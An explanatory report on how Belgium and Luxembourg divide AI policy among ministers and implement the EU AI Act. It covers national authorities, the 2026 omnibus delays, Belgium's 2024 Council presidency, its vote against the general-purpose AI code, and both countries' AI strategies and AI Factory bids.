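# Belgium and Luxembourg: AI ministers, national AI strategies and AI Act authorities

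## The ministers responsible for AI and what the AI Act asks of their governments

Belgium and Luxembourg each divide AI policy among several ministers. In Belgium's federal government, Vanessa Matz is in charge of digital policy, David Clarinval heads the economy ministry, which has coordinated preparations for the EU's AI Act, and Jean-Luc Crucke is politically responsible for the regulator that is due to enforce the Act. In Luxembourg's government, Elisabeth Margue handles the Act from within the prime minister's ministry, and Stéphanie Obertin is in charge of digitalisation and research. Mathieu Michel in Belgium and Xavier Bettel in Luxembourg shaped the digital portfolios that Matz and Obertin took over.

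| Country | Office | Holder | Dates | AI tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Secretary of state for digitalisation | Mathieu Michel | October 2020 to February 2025 | Digital policy and privacy |
| Belgium | Minister of Public Action and Modernisation | Vanessa Matz | From 3 February 2025; in office on 27 November 2026 | Digital law, AI in the federal administration, privacy, science policy |
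| Belgium | Minister of Employment, Economy and Agriculture | David Clarinval | From 3 February 2025 | Economy ministry, which coordinates the AI Act's implementation |
| Belgium | Minister of Mobility, Climate and Ecological Transition | Jean-Luc Crucke | From 3 February 2025 | Political responsibility for the telecoms regulator |
| Luxembourg | Prime minister and minister for digitalisation | Xavier Bettel | December 2018 to November 2023 | Digital government, media and communications |
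| Luxembourg | Minister delegate for digitalisation | Marc Hansen | December 2018 to November 2023 | Digital government, under Bettel |
| Luxembourg | Minister for digitalisation, and for research and higher education | Stéphanie Obertin | From 17 November 2023 | AI in state services, public research |
| Luxembourg | Minister of justice, and minister delegate for media and connectivity | Elisabeth Margue | From 17 November 2023 | The AI Act and the national bill that applies it |

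### What the AI Act leaves to governments

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly, so national parliaments do not have to rewrite its rules as national law. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as large language models. National bodies supervise most AI systems in use or on sale, and the Act requires each government to provide three kinds of these bodies.

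A market surveillance authority checks AI systems, investigates breaches and can act against them. The Act builds on EU product law, which already had such authorities for toys, machines and radios. A country may have several, but one must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, which are called notified bodies once approved. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products.

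The manufacturer of a medical scanner that uses AI, for example, goes to a notified body for its certificate. The notifying authority checks that this body is competent but does not examine the scanner. If the scanner later turns out to break the rules, the market surveillance authority steps in. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products never go through a notified body. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, explains that third-party certification applies to biometric systems in certain cases, and otherwise only to products that already needed it under older law.

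The third kind of authority, the fundamental rights authority, is an existing body that protects rights such as equality or privacy. Article 77 of the Act gives these bodies the power to demand documents about high-risk systems when their work requires it.

Governments have wide freedom in how they organise their AI Act authorities. Cyprus made its communications commissioner the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact, while Finland spread the work over many existing agencies. Under any arrangement, the authorities must be independent and have enough staff, money and technical knowledge.

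Member states had until 2 November 2024 to publish their lists of fundamental rights authorities, and all 27 have since named theirs. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities, and most missed that deadline. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one authority in place, and six had appointed nobody. Luxembourg, which had a bill before parliament, was among the twelve, and Belgium was among the six.

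Governments must also write the rules on penalties, within maximum fines set by the Act. The highest maximum, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Each state decides who imposes the fines and to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

Finally, each state must provide a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which developers can test a system before they sell it. States may do this alone or jointly. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. In April 2026 the European Parliament invited national parliamentarians to Brussels to compare progress on sandboxes, according to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament.

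### The timetable since July 2026

The AI Act applies in stages, and the EU has changed the dates of some of them. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, approved them on 29 June 2026, according to Lexgo's *AI rules are changing again* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the AI omnibus and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

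| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, except the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
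| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the two postponements are 16 and 12 months and that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The duty to name authorities therefore still applies, more than a year after its deadline.

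Governments are partly responsible for the delay. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), the French text of the omnibus, attributes the heavier-than-planned compliance burden to delays in both the technical standards and the national frameworks for governance and certification. Companies could hardly prepare for inspections while the authorities that would carry them out did not yet exist.

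For a government that is behind, the extra time helps only with the high-risk rules. The prohibitions are not delayed, and the two new ones apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover providers that market "undressing" apps and the people who use AI to make such images. A country without a market surveillance authority can still prosecute under its criminal law, but it has no body that can use the Act's powers against the product.

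The omnibus also changed the Act's provisions on AI literacy. The 2024 text obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood the AI they worked with. Under the new text, companies are to take measures that support such learning, and the recitals call for the Commission and the member states to help with training and information. Providing that help is a task more for ministries of education and digital affairs than for inspectors.

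### Belgium: a federal minister with limits

Belgium is a federation in which no level of government ranks above another. The federal state keeps justice, defence, most of social security, telecoms and product safety. Three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital) run most economic and innovation policy in their territory. Three communities, organised by language (Flemish, French and German-speaking), run education, culture and media. A federal minister for digital affairs can therefore write rules for the federal administration but cannot direct a school's use of AI or a Flemish research grant. The AI Act covers areas run by different governments, since its high-risk list includes education as well as policing. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a 2024 survey, found that all three regions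 had separate AI strategies and that interministerial commissions and the federal directorate for European affairs helped with coordination.

Mathieu Michel, of the French-speaking liberal party MR, became secretary of state for digitalisation on 1 October 2020. He was also responsible for administrative simplification, privacy and the agency that manages federal buildings. He held the post until February 2025 and was in office when the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act under Belgium's presidency.

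Under Belgium's constitution, a secretary of state belongs to the government but is the deputy of a minister and has no seat in the Council of Ministers, where the government takes its collective decisions. Michel was deputy to the prime minister, Alexander De Croo, and needed De Croo's signature as well as his own to put a bill before parliament.

Matz, of the centrist party Les Engagés, took over on 3 February 2025 with the full rank of minister. Kroet (2025), in *Belgium to harness AI to find criminals with first dedicated minister*, described her as the first federal minister "tasked with digitalisation, AI and privacy". This is correct for the three responsibilities combined, but De Croo had been minister for the digital agenda from 2014, and Michel had already been responsible for both digitalisation and privacy at a rank below minister.

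Belgium.be's *Composition of the Belgian federal government* lists Matz as Minister of Public Action and Modernization, with a portfolio covering digital affairs, science policy, the civil service, state-owned companies and the government's property. None of the fifteen members on the list, all of them ministers, has AI in their title. Matz also writes the law on post and telecoms, and a committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2026) examined her privacy policy on 4 February 2026.

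Much of Matz's AI work concerns the state's own use of the technology. *Avis sur la section 06* (Prévot, 2026), a parliamentary report on her digital and telecoms budget, records a debate on 25 February 2026 about her plans to bring AI into public services. Michael Freilich, of the Flemish nationalist party N-VA, asked how many full-time posts AI might save, and observed that her goals were ambitious while her budgets barely differed from earlier years. She has since won the government's agreement to a Federal Digital Agency, which is expected to sit within the ministry for Policy and Support (BOSA), according to Telecompaper's *Belgian govt approves new federal digital agency*. The agency's remit includes AI, cloud storage, cybersecurity and data management, BRF's *Neue Digitalagentur für föderale Dienste soll 100 Millionen einsparen* reports. Matz also speaks for Belgium on AI in the EU.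 Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns* reported her explanation of the country's vote against the code for general-purpose models.

Implementing the AI Act is mainly another ministry's job. When the OECD wrote its note, it named the economy ministry (the Federal Public Service Economy) as the coordinator, and this seems to have remained so after the change of government. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Note de politique générale* (2026), a policy note of 26 January 2026 on the telecoms regulator BIPT, describes BIPT as still helping the economy ministry implement the Act. The officials of Clarinval, the deputy prime minister in charge of the economy, therefore lead the work, although the policy note does not formally state this.

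Crucke signed that note. He is responsible for BIPT, although nothing in his title suggests telecoms. This arrangement is deliberate, and a policy text before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives bases it on two principles of good governance: whoever oversees state-owned companies should not also be responsible for their regulator, and whoever drafts the law should not supervise its application. Under these principles, Matz should not be responsible for BIPT, because she oversees two companies it regulates, the postal company bpost and the telecoms company Proximus, and drafts the law for their markets.

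According to *Avis sur la section 06* (Truyman, 2026), the report of the committee that examined Crucke's note, Freilich accepted the logic of a separate minister for the regulator. But he objected that Matz is still responsible for both the rules for post and telecoms and the state's companies in those markets, and said the EU had also expressed reservations about this. The formal separation is also weaker politically because Matz and Crucke belong to the same party. Dividing the responsibilities makes the AI Act harder to coordinate, since a bill to give BIPT its powers has to satisfy the economy ministry that prepares it, the minister for digital law and the minister responsible for the regulator's staff and money.

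All of this depends on a government under strain. Matz was still in office on 27 November 2026, when Business AM's *Le gouvernement fédéral dépense 424 millions d'euros par an pour des consultants* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved her plan to cut spending on outside consultants. Ten days later, Prime Minister Bart De Wever opened budget talks with the coalition's party leaders. Business AM's *De Wever entame une réunion budgétaire cruciale avec les présidents de partis* (2026) reported that they had until 31 December to find €10 billion and that the government would fall without a deal.

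### Luxembourg: from one digital minister to two

Luxembourg has no regions or communities with their own laws, so only cabinet ministers share responsibility for AI. Between 2018 and 2023, ministerial responsibility lay almost entirely with Xavier Bettel of the liberal Democratic Party, who had been prime minister since 2013. His second government created a ministry for digitalisation in December 2018, and he took the portfolio himself. He was also minister for communications and media, which put him in charge of the department in the Ministry of State (the prime minister's own ministry) that handled EU digital policy.

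Marc Hansen, the minister for the civil service, served under Bettel as minister delegate for digitalisation. A minister delegate in Luxembourg looks after part of another minister's portfolio, while that minister keeps overall responsibility. Claude Meisch was responsible for research, and another minister was responsible for the economy.

The elections of October 2023 led to a coalition of the Christian Social People's Party and the Democratic Party under Luc Frieden, which took office on 17 November 2023. Bettel became deputy prime minister and foreign minister, and his two digital portfolios went to ministers from different parties. Obertin, of the Democratic Party, became minister for digitalisation and for research and higher education. Margue, of the Christian Social People's Party, became minister of justice and minister delegate to the prime minister for media and connectivity.

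In Luxembourg, Margue is responsible for the AI Act, not the minister for digitalisation. The department for media, connectivity and digital policy, still part of the Ministry of State, handles the file. In December 2024 Margue introduced bill 8476, which would name Luxembourg's authorities under the Act. The chain of responsibility is simpler than Belgium's because Margue both speaks for the file in parliament and directs the officials who drafted the bill, and they work in the prime minister's own ministry.

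Obertin remains responsible for the practical side of AI in government. Her ministry runs online public services and oversees the state's IT centre, and her research portfolio covers the University of Luxembourg and the national research fund. The AI Act, which is Margue's responsibility, also affects Obertin's work, because public services that use high-risk systems have duties under it, including human oversight.

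## Belgium's part in adopting the AI Act and its later positions in Brussels

Belgium chaired the Council of the EU from January to June 2024, during the AI Act's last stages. Spain had already brokered the political deal in December 2023, so Belgium had to turn it into a finished legal text, keep the other governments' support and bring it to the final votes. After its presidency ended, Belgium could argue for its own views again, and in July 2025 it voted against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

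### What a Council presidency can and cannot do

The Council of the EU adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament, and its member states take turns chairing it for six months each. According to the Council, the chair plans and runs most meetings, sets the agenda, suggests compromises and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. Luxembourg's next turn is in the first half of 2029.

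Officials go through a draft in working parties, then pass it to the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), which consists of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Ministers often only confirm what the ambassadors have settled.

The presidency can only negotiate within a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who gave Spain a revised one for the AI Act only days before the last round of talks. A law of this kind also needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any change to a text already agreed with Parliament needs Parliament's consent.

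The presidency is also supposed to be neutral. According to CVCE's *The Presidency*, it does not speak for its national delegation and sits apart from it at the table. But Häge (2019) points out in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that governments have given the chair procedural powers over the agenda and compromises, which a country could use for its own ends. For the AI Act, Belgium's most useful power was probably its control of the calendar.

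### From political deal to adopted law

| Date | Step | Country in the chair |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | Portugal |
| 6 December 2022 | Governments agree their negotiating position | Czechia |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position and talks begin | Sweden |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | Spain |
| 2 February 2024 | Ambassadors approve the final text | Belgium |
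| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the text | Belgium |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | Belgium |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the Official Journal | Hungary |

Agence Europe's *AI, high-speed networks and cybersecurity* reported that Belgium, in its work programme, promised only to "strive to finalise any remaining work" on the Act. Time was short because Parliament would stop sitting in April ahead of the June elections, and any law not passed by then would have had to wait for a new Parliament.

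The December deal covered the AI Act's binding articles. In January, officials from the Council and Parliament worked to align the recitals with them. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts and officials interpret the articles. The drafts leaked on 22 January as a 258-page text and an 892-page table comparing the negotiating positions, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024).

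In the week of the leak, the Belgian presidency had already told members of the European Parliament that the vote would take place in the first week of February, according to the Parliament's *Belgium Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2024). On 24 January, nine days before the vote, it presented the final version at a technical meeting, where most governments objected that they had not had time to study it, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws*.

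Two days after that meeting, the presidency sent the ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). It explained under 14 headings what the governments had kept and given up in the deal. For example, they had kept several exceptions for the police and in return had accepted that data protection authorities, or other bodies designated under EU law on police data, would supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement. They had also kept the freedom to name one or several national authorities.

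#### The governments that hesitated

France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules for the most powerful AI models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* attributed the French and German campaign to a wish to protect national champions. Austria, by contrast, thought the Act protected personal data too weakly. A concession to France would therefore not have satisfied Austria, and might have lost votes in Parliament.

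Blocking the Act took at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. These four had nearly half, but the other three could not have blocked it without Germany, because they were too few and represented only about 30%. On 30 January, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that the country would support the Act after his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections.

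France held out longer. The office of its economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, asked for new negotiations with Parliament, but the Belgian presidency replied that there was no time, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. France then agreed too, though accounts differ on what it got in exchange. The French economy ministry told Agence Europe that its position had changed "because we have been heard", citing regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk and a recital protecting business secrets. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France backed down on both that threshold and disclosure of the copyrighted works used in training.

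The presidency's note better supports Open Future's version. The threshold stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model, although the governments had wanted one ten times higher. The duty to keep it up to date and the recital on trade secrets were in the text by 26 January. France's gain in the last week seems to have been a declaration by the Commission on how it would apply the Act. In it, the Commission promised expert groups on the overlap with other product rules, a template for summaries of training data, and flexibility in updating the criteria for powerful models.

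On 2 February the 27 ambassadors, including Luxembourg's, approved the text unanimously, as Germany's economy ministry, BMWK (2024), confirmed. They also authorised a letter, sent to Parliament the same day, promising that the Council would accept the Act if Parliament adopted exactly this wording. After that, any government that wanted changes would have had to break a written commitment.

#### The final votes

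Two parliamentary committees backed the text on 13 February, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The full Parliament followed on 13 March with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024) shows that members voted on a compromise that replaced the Commission's proposal and was the only amendment tabled. Lawyer-linguists still had to finish checking that all the language versions had the same legal meaning.

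The ambassadors cleared the corrected text on 15 May, and ministers adopted it without discussion on 21 May, on the same list as four energy laws. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record Hungarian votes against three of the energy laws and none against the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) called the vote unanimous.

Austria voted in favour but attached a long list of objections. It thought the exceptions for live facial recognition and similar police techniques in public places were too broad, and it also wanted a ban on using these techniques with recorded footage. France also attached a statement, mainly to hold the Commission to its February declaration.

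Petra De Sutter, the deputy prime minister responsible for telecoms, and Mathieu Michel spoke for the Belgian presidency on 21 May 2024. A Belga report carried by European Newsroom credited Michel with steering the approval procedure. At Belgium's initiative, the ministers also debated how to apply the EU's new digital laws consistently, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). Belgium still had no AI Act authority two years later.

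#### How much credit Belgium deserves

Belgium deserves credit for finishing the AI Act, but little for its content. It was the seventh country to chair the Council during the negotiations. A note by the Council of the EU shows that negotiators had provisionally agreed a large share of the articles before the last round of talks in December 2023. That round settled all the remaining political questions before Belgium took the chair.

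Factors other than Belgian diplomacy also helped persuade the doubtful governments. Germany agreed to support the Act when a party in its governing coalition dropped its objections, and the Commission issued the declaration that reassured France.

Still, a less determined chair might have granted France its extra talks, and with the elections so close this could have delayed the Act by many months. Belgium delivered a complete text within a month, refused to reopen it and held the vote on schedule, while handling many other files. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council hails its legislative successes* (2024) reported that Prime Minister Alexander De Croo counted 67 legislative agreements by 12 April.

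### Michel's case for the Act and its Belgian critics

Michel presented the Act as good for citizens and industry. He said in the Council's press release, reproduced in ERTICO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*, that it stressed "trust, transparency and accountability" while letting the technology "flourish and boost European innovation". He told Belga News Agency (*EU's AI Act gets green light*) that the EU had found a balance between encouraging the use of AI and respecting fundamental rights.

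Michel emphasised the economic side in his other remarks. In January he had told Parliament's industry committee that AI legislation was one of four priorities, along with digital identity, digital skills and blockchain, that would make the EU a leader in digital innovation. In May, commenting on the Council's plans for future digital policy, he called for a balance between innovation, regulatory burden and economic security, IEU Monitoring reported. These remarks are general, and it is hard to tell his own views from the position he had to take as a representative of all 27 governments.

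Some of the criticism came from the presidency's own citizens' panel, which brought together 60 randomly selected Belgians over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss AI. Their report found a gap between citizens' concerns and the Act, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024). The panel objected that the Act did not mention AI's environmental impact, and was surprised that it treated deepfakes as low risk.

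The first objection is overstated, because the Act lists environmental protection among its purposes and requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use. But the panel had noticed a real limit. According to the presidency's note to the ambassadors, the later references to risk in the text cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the governments had wanted. The Act requires labels on deepfakes but did not originally ban any category of them. The EU has since moved some way towards the panel's view by banning, in 2026, AI that produces intimate images without consent.

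Michel addressed neither point in his published comments on the day of adoption. Amnesty International had earlier urged the presidency to lead governments in closing "remaining gaps and loopholes" in the draft. Belgium had little room to do so, because any substantial change required reopening the December deal, which it was also refusing to do for France.

### The vote against the code of practice

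On 31 July 2025, with Vanessa Matz now in charge of digital policy, Belgium voted against the code of practice in the AI Board, where representatives of the member states coordinate how the Act is applied. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Matz objected that the code did too little to protect copyright. EU law generally allows developers to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. Belgium wanted a simpler way to opt out and guarantees of fair compensation, Belga News Agency reported. Belgium also wanted AI companies to exclude websites that distribute illegal content from their searches, including non-commercial ones. Matz accepted that the text had improved during the discussions but still found it insufficient.

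The vote did not stop the code. When Belga reported the result, the code had already been published and had 26 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, but its objection was very different from Belgium's. It said the code created legal uncertainty. Belgium and other dissatisfied countries obtained an acknowledgement from the Commission that it might have to review and amend the code earlier than the law requires. This did not commit the Commission to strengthening the copyright rules, and Matz said she would keep working on behalf of journalists, publishers, producers and creators.

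A stronger code would also have had limited effect, since companies may refuse to sign it and comply with the Act in another way. The Commission warned only that companies that do this may face closer oversight. Whether or not they sign, companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Belgium held the Council presidency in February 2024, when it steered through a text that reassured France about business secrets. The presidency is not supposed to press its own country's views, so Belgium's conduct then is little evidence of what it thought about copyright, and its later position may not be a change.

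### The AI omnibus

There is less public information on the 2026 amendments to the Act. Under Cyprus's Council presidency, the governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May and adopted the law on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists these as collective decisions, without showing what Belgium or Luxembourg asked for. Both countries gained time to set up a regulatory sandbox, because the amendments moved the deadline to 2 December 2027.

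## The national AI strategies and the bodies that carry them out

Belgium has had a federal AI plan since 2022, but it came with little funding, and the regions, especially Flanders, spend far more. Luxembourg published its first AI strategy in 2019 and a second in 2025. It has also won an AI Factory, a type of European computing centre that Belgium bid for unsuccessfully.

### AI4Belgium, the coalition of 2019

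AI4Belgium began in March 2019 as a coalition of companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. Wery (2019), in *La Belgique a (enfin) un plan stratégique pour l'intelligence artificielle*, credits ministers Alexander De Croo and Philippe De Backer with the push behind it and describes an ambitious roadmap ranging from education to start-up financing. The coalition's recommendations covered training, responsible use of data, adoption by companies, research and innovation, and public services.

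The strategic plan in the title of Wery's article was a set of proposals from a coalition. The federal cabinet did not adopt its own plan until October 2022, so the title's claim that Belgium "finally" had one was slightly premature.

AI4Belgium still exists and now works closely with the federal ministry BOSA. The two prepared more than 40 events for a week on AI in March 2026, according to news.belgium.be's *EU AI Week 2026* (2026). One was a hackathon where 120 people were to build AI agents for office work such as preparing public tenders. The AI Gov working group, which studies uses of AI in the administration, also operates under the AI4Belgium name.

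### The National Convergence Plan of 2022

The Council of Ministers approved the National Convergence Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence on 28 October 2022, when Mathieu Michel was in charge of digital policy. ActuIA reported at the time that the regions were already carrying out their own AI plans.

BOSA's *National convergence plan for the development of artificial intelligence* lists nine aims:

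- trustworthy AI
- cybersecurity
- competitiveness
- a data-driven economy with strong infrastructure
- health care
- sustainable mobility
- environmental protection
- lifelong training
- better services and protection for citizens

The plan had around 70 lines of action under these aims and focused mainly on health and pharmaceuticals, according to Belga's *Belgium wants to become European leader in AI*. Michel said the plan should make Belgium a European leader in AI.

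BOSA and the economy ministry were to set up a steering committee to make proposals and answer questions about AI at federal level. This seems to be the Orientation Committee, which the OECD dates to May 2024, a year and a half after the plan. Its members come from federal and regional authorities, universities, regulators and industry, and it only gives advice. In the same month, Belgium established an independent Data and AI Ethics Advisory Committee. Belgium also has an AI observatory, which gathers data on applications, start-ups, research and training so that the government can track the results of its policy.

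Funding specific to the plan is harder to identify. BOSA runs an AI Fund of €3 million a year, which pays for applied research in the plan's priority areas, including health and cybersecurity.

### The regions' plans and budgets

The OECD's figures are not complete, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Government | Main AI programme | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | National Convergence Plan | AI Fund of €3 million a year |
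| Flanders | Flanders AI Policy Plan | €153.5 million in 2024 |
| Wallonia | DigitalWallonia4.ai | Includes €32 million for one research project, 2021–2026 |
| Brussels-Capital | AI strategy for 2024–2029, within the regional innovation plan | No total given |

Comparing the federal AI Fund's €3 million with the Flemish total of €153.5 million somewhat exaggerates the gap. The Flemish total includes €118.5 million that AI projects received from the region's ordinary research and innovation funds. The AI plan itself received €35 million, still almost twelve times the federal AI Fund. The federal state also spends money outside the fund. For example, it contributed €5 million to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and the three regions together added €10.5 million.

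Flanders pays for a research programme, help for companies, an AI academy and a centre that studies the social side of data and AI. External evaluators regularly check the Flemish plan, and in 2024 they wanted more of the research to reach industry. Wallonia works more directly with individual firms. Its Start IA scheme gives a company 40 hours with an AI expert to look for useful projects, and Tremplin IA then helps it develop a proof of concept. A BOSA official sits on the Walloon steering committee, one of the few practical links between federal and regional AI policy. In Brussels, the research agency Innoviris funds AI projects, and two universities jointly run FARI, an institute that coordinates 300 researchers.

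### AI in the federal administration under Matz

Vanessa Matz, the digital minister, has the most influence over the federal government's own use of AI. The main instrument so far is a charter for the responsible use of AI in public services, which sets out principles such as transparency and human oversight. More than 40 services had signed it by 25 February 2026, when Matz answered questions in parliament, according to Prévot's parliamentary report. Signing is voluntary, and the charter adds no penalties to those in existing law.

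Matz also wants a centre of expertise to coordinate AI across the federal administration. It would combine and strengthen existing units such as the observatory and an AI Lab, whose means are limited while demand, she says, is exploding. In February the idea was still under study. She had asked BOSA to list current AI projects and set priorities, so the government did not yet have a full picture of its AI use.

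Asked how many posts AI might save, she gave no estimate and said the aim is to free officials from repetitive tasks, not to replace them.

Jeroen Van Lysebettens, of the green group Ecolo-Groen, pressed Matz on which AI products officials may use. He agreed with her move to restrict DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, because he thought the product broke European privacy rules. But he named others that raise similar concerns, including Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's X, and agents such as Manus and OpenClaw, which carry out tasks by themselves. He asked for the criteria behind such decisions instead of a list of forbidden systems. In her recorded answers, Matz described the charter but gave no test for allowing or blocking a product, which leaves a practical gap because new AI products appear much faster than a minister can ban them one at a time.

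### The Federal Digital Agency

The Federal Digital Agency is Matz's response to the fragmentation of federal IT. On 10 July 2026, the Council of Ministers approved a strategic direction with seven pillars, including "innovation and artificial intelligence", according to news.belgium.be's *Création de l'Agence fédérale digitale* (2026). It authorised Matz to start only the first phase, which covers two steering bodies and a shared digital foundation.

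For the later phases, she still has to present an implementation plan, an organisation chart, a funding model and an estimate of the staff and money required. The first phase covers AI only where it depends on the shared foundation. The planned centre of expertise does not appear in the decision. The €100 million in the headline of BRF's report is the amount the agency should save, not its budget.

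On 18 July the ministers approved a preliminary bill to transfer Belnet, which provides the network for universities and public bodies, to BOSA, according to news.belgium.be's *Transfert de Belnet vers le SPF BOSA* (2026). The agency is also supposed to have a pool of in-house IT consultants, so that ministries need fewer outside ones. Meanwhile, the government continues to buy expertise, and in June 2026 it agreed to tender a framework contract that includes chatbots and AI and is open to the federal administrations, according to news.belgium.be's *Marché public pour de l'expertise IT et les licences associées*.

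### Agoria's complaint

In early 2026 Agoria, the federation of Belgian technology companies, complained that Belgium still had no national AI plan a year into the government's term. Its chief executive, Bart Steukers, made the case in Solutions Magazine's *The lack of an AI strategy*. Agoria said nobody had turned the 2022 plan into action, projects or investment budgets, while France had been investing in its digital strategy for over ten years and Germany, Finland and Estonia were speeding up.

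Agoria wants a strategy that creates Belgian AI "champions", builds data centres and supercomputers, invests in training and lets companies test products under supervision. Steukers argued that AI could add a percentage point to yearly growth, which would double Belgium's current rate. He cited "recent economic studies" without naming them, so the estimate is a weak basis for a budget. Agoria's members would benefit directly from some of its proposals, such as larger tax deductions for AI projects.

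The complaint about the 2022 plan is overstated, since the fund, the observatory, the committees and the charter all exist. But Agoria is right about investment, because most of these bodies advise or monitor, and €3 million a year is too little to build an industry.

Matz does not appear to have replied to Agoria directly. In a statement published on 26 February 2026, she presented Belgium's approach as based on the charter, the AI Act, the planned AI Antenna and an update of the Convergence Plan with nine strategic priorities. The 2022 plan also had nine aims, so the update may not have changed much in substance. The government does not seem to have published an updated text by early December 2026, and no separate national plan appears to have replaced the old one. In Belga's *Belgium ranks among top 5 in Europe for AI use by businesses*, Matz has since called for "an ambitious and coherent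 strategy", which is close to what Agoria was asking for.

### Luxembourg's strategies of 2019 and 2025

Luxembourg's government under Xavier Bettel published *Artificial Intelligence: a strategic vision for Luxembourg* in May 2019. It wanted the country to be among the world's most advanced digital societies, build a sustainable, data-driven economy, and develop AI that serves people. It would be hard to tell when Luxembourg had achieved these goals, as with Belgium's goal of becoming a European leader.

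Luxembourg's work in the public sector was more concrete. Through the AI4Gov programme, ministries and agencies proposed their own AI projects and received support to try them out. Projects therefore began with the offices that knew the problems, whereas Belgium's planned centre of expertise would coordinate centrally.

Luxembourg also acquired a national supercomputer, MeluXina, which opened in June 2021. LuxProvide, a publicly owned company, operates it for researchers and businesses. MeluXina is only partly a result of the AI strategy, because it also does many other kinds of computing, but it meant that Luxembourg had a supercomputer and an experienced operator before the recent surge in demand for AI computing power.

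On 19 May 2025, Luc Frieden's government in Luxembourg presented a new AI strategy together with strategies for data and quantum technology, under the shared title *Accelerating Digital Sovereignty 2030*. Publishing the three together makes sense because training a model requires data and computing power as well as AI specialists, and because the government divides digital policy among several ministers. The AI Factory is the flagship project. A campaign called AI4LUX followed in March 2026.

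### The competition for AI Factories

The EU awards AI Factories through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership that buys and runs supercomputers with the participating countries. An AI Factory combines computing power with people who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC opened a call on 10 September 2024 with €800 million available. Countries had to propose a new AI supercomputer and a support centre together, and could add an experimental computing platform.

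Luxembourg's bid for an AI Factory was among the first seven selected, in December 2024. LuxProvide leads the factory, which focuses on finance, space, cybersecurity and the green economy. The new supercomputer, MeluXina-AI, was due in 2026, with the EU and Luxembourg sharing the cost.

Belgium applied for a European AI factory in 2025, with the support of the regions. It proposed two linked sites, one in Zellik in Flanders and one in Charleroi in Wallonia, where the research centre Cenaero already had a supercomputer. Cenaero worked on the technical side with Imec, the Flemish chip research institute. The estimated cost was €80 million, of which the EU would have paid half, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium applies for European AI factory*.

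The bid failed in October 2025, as Belga's *Belgium misses out on European support for AI Factory* reported, while six other countries succeeded. In February 2026, Van Lysebettens asked Matz why it had failed and what Belgium could learn from it. She answered only that she had already dealt with the subject at length in committee. These exchanges contain no evidence that the split between two sites, which has an obvious political logic in Belgium, caused the failure.

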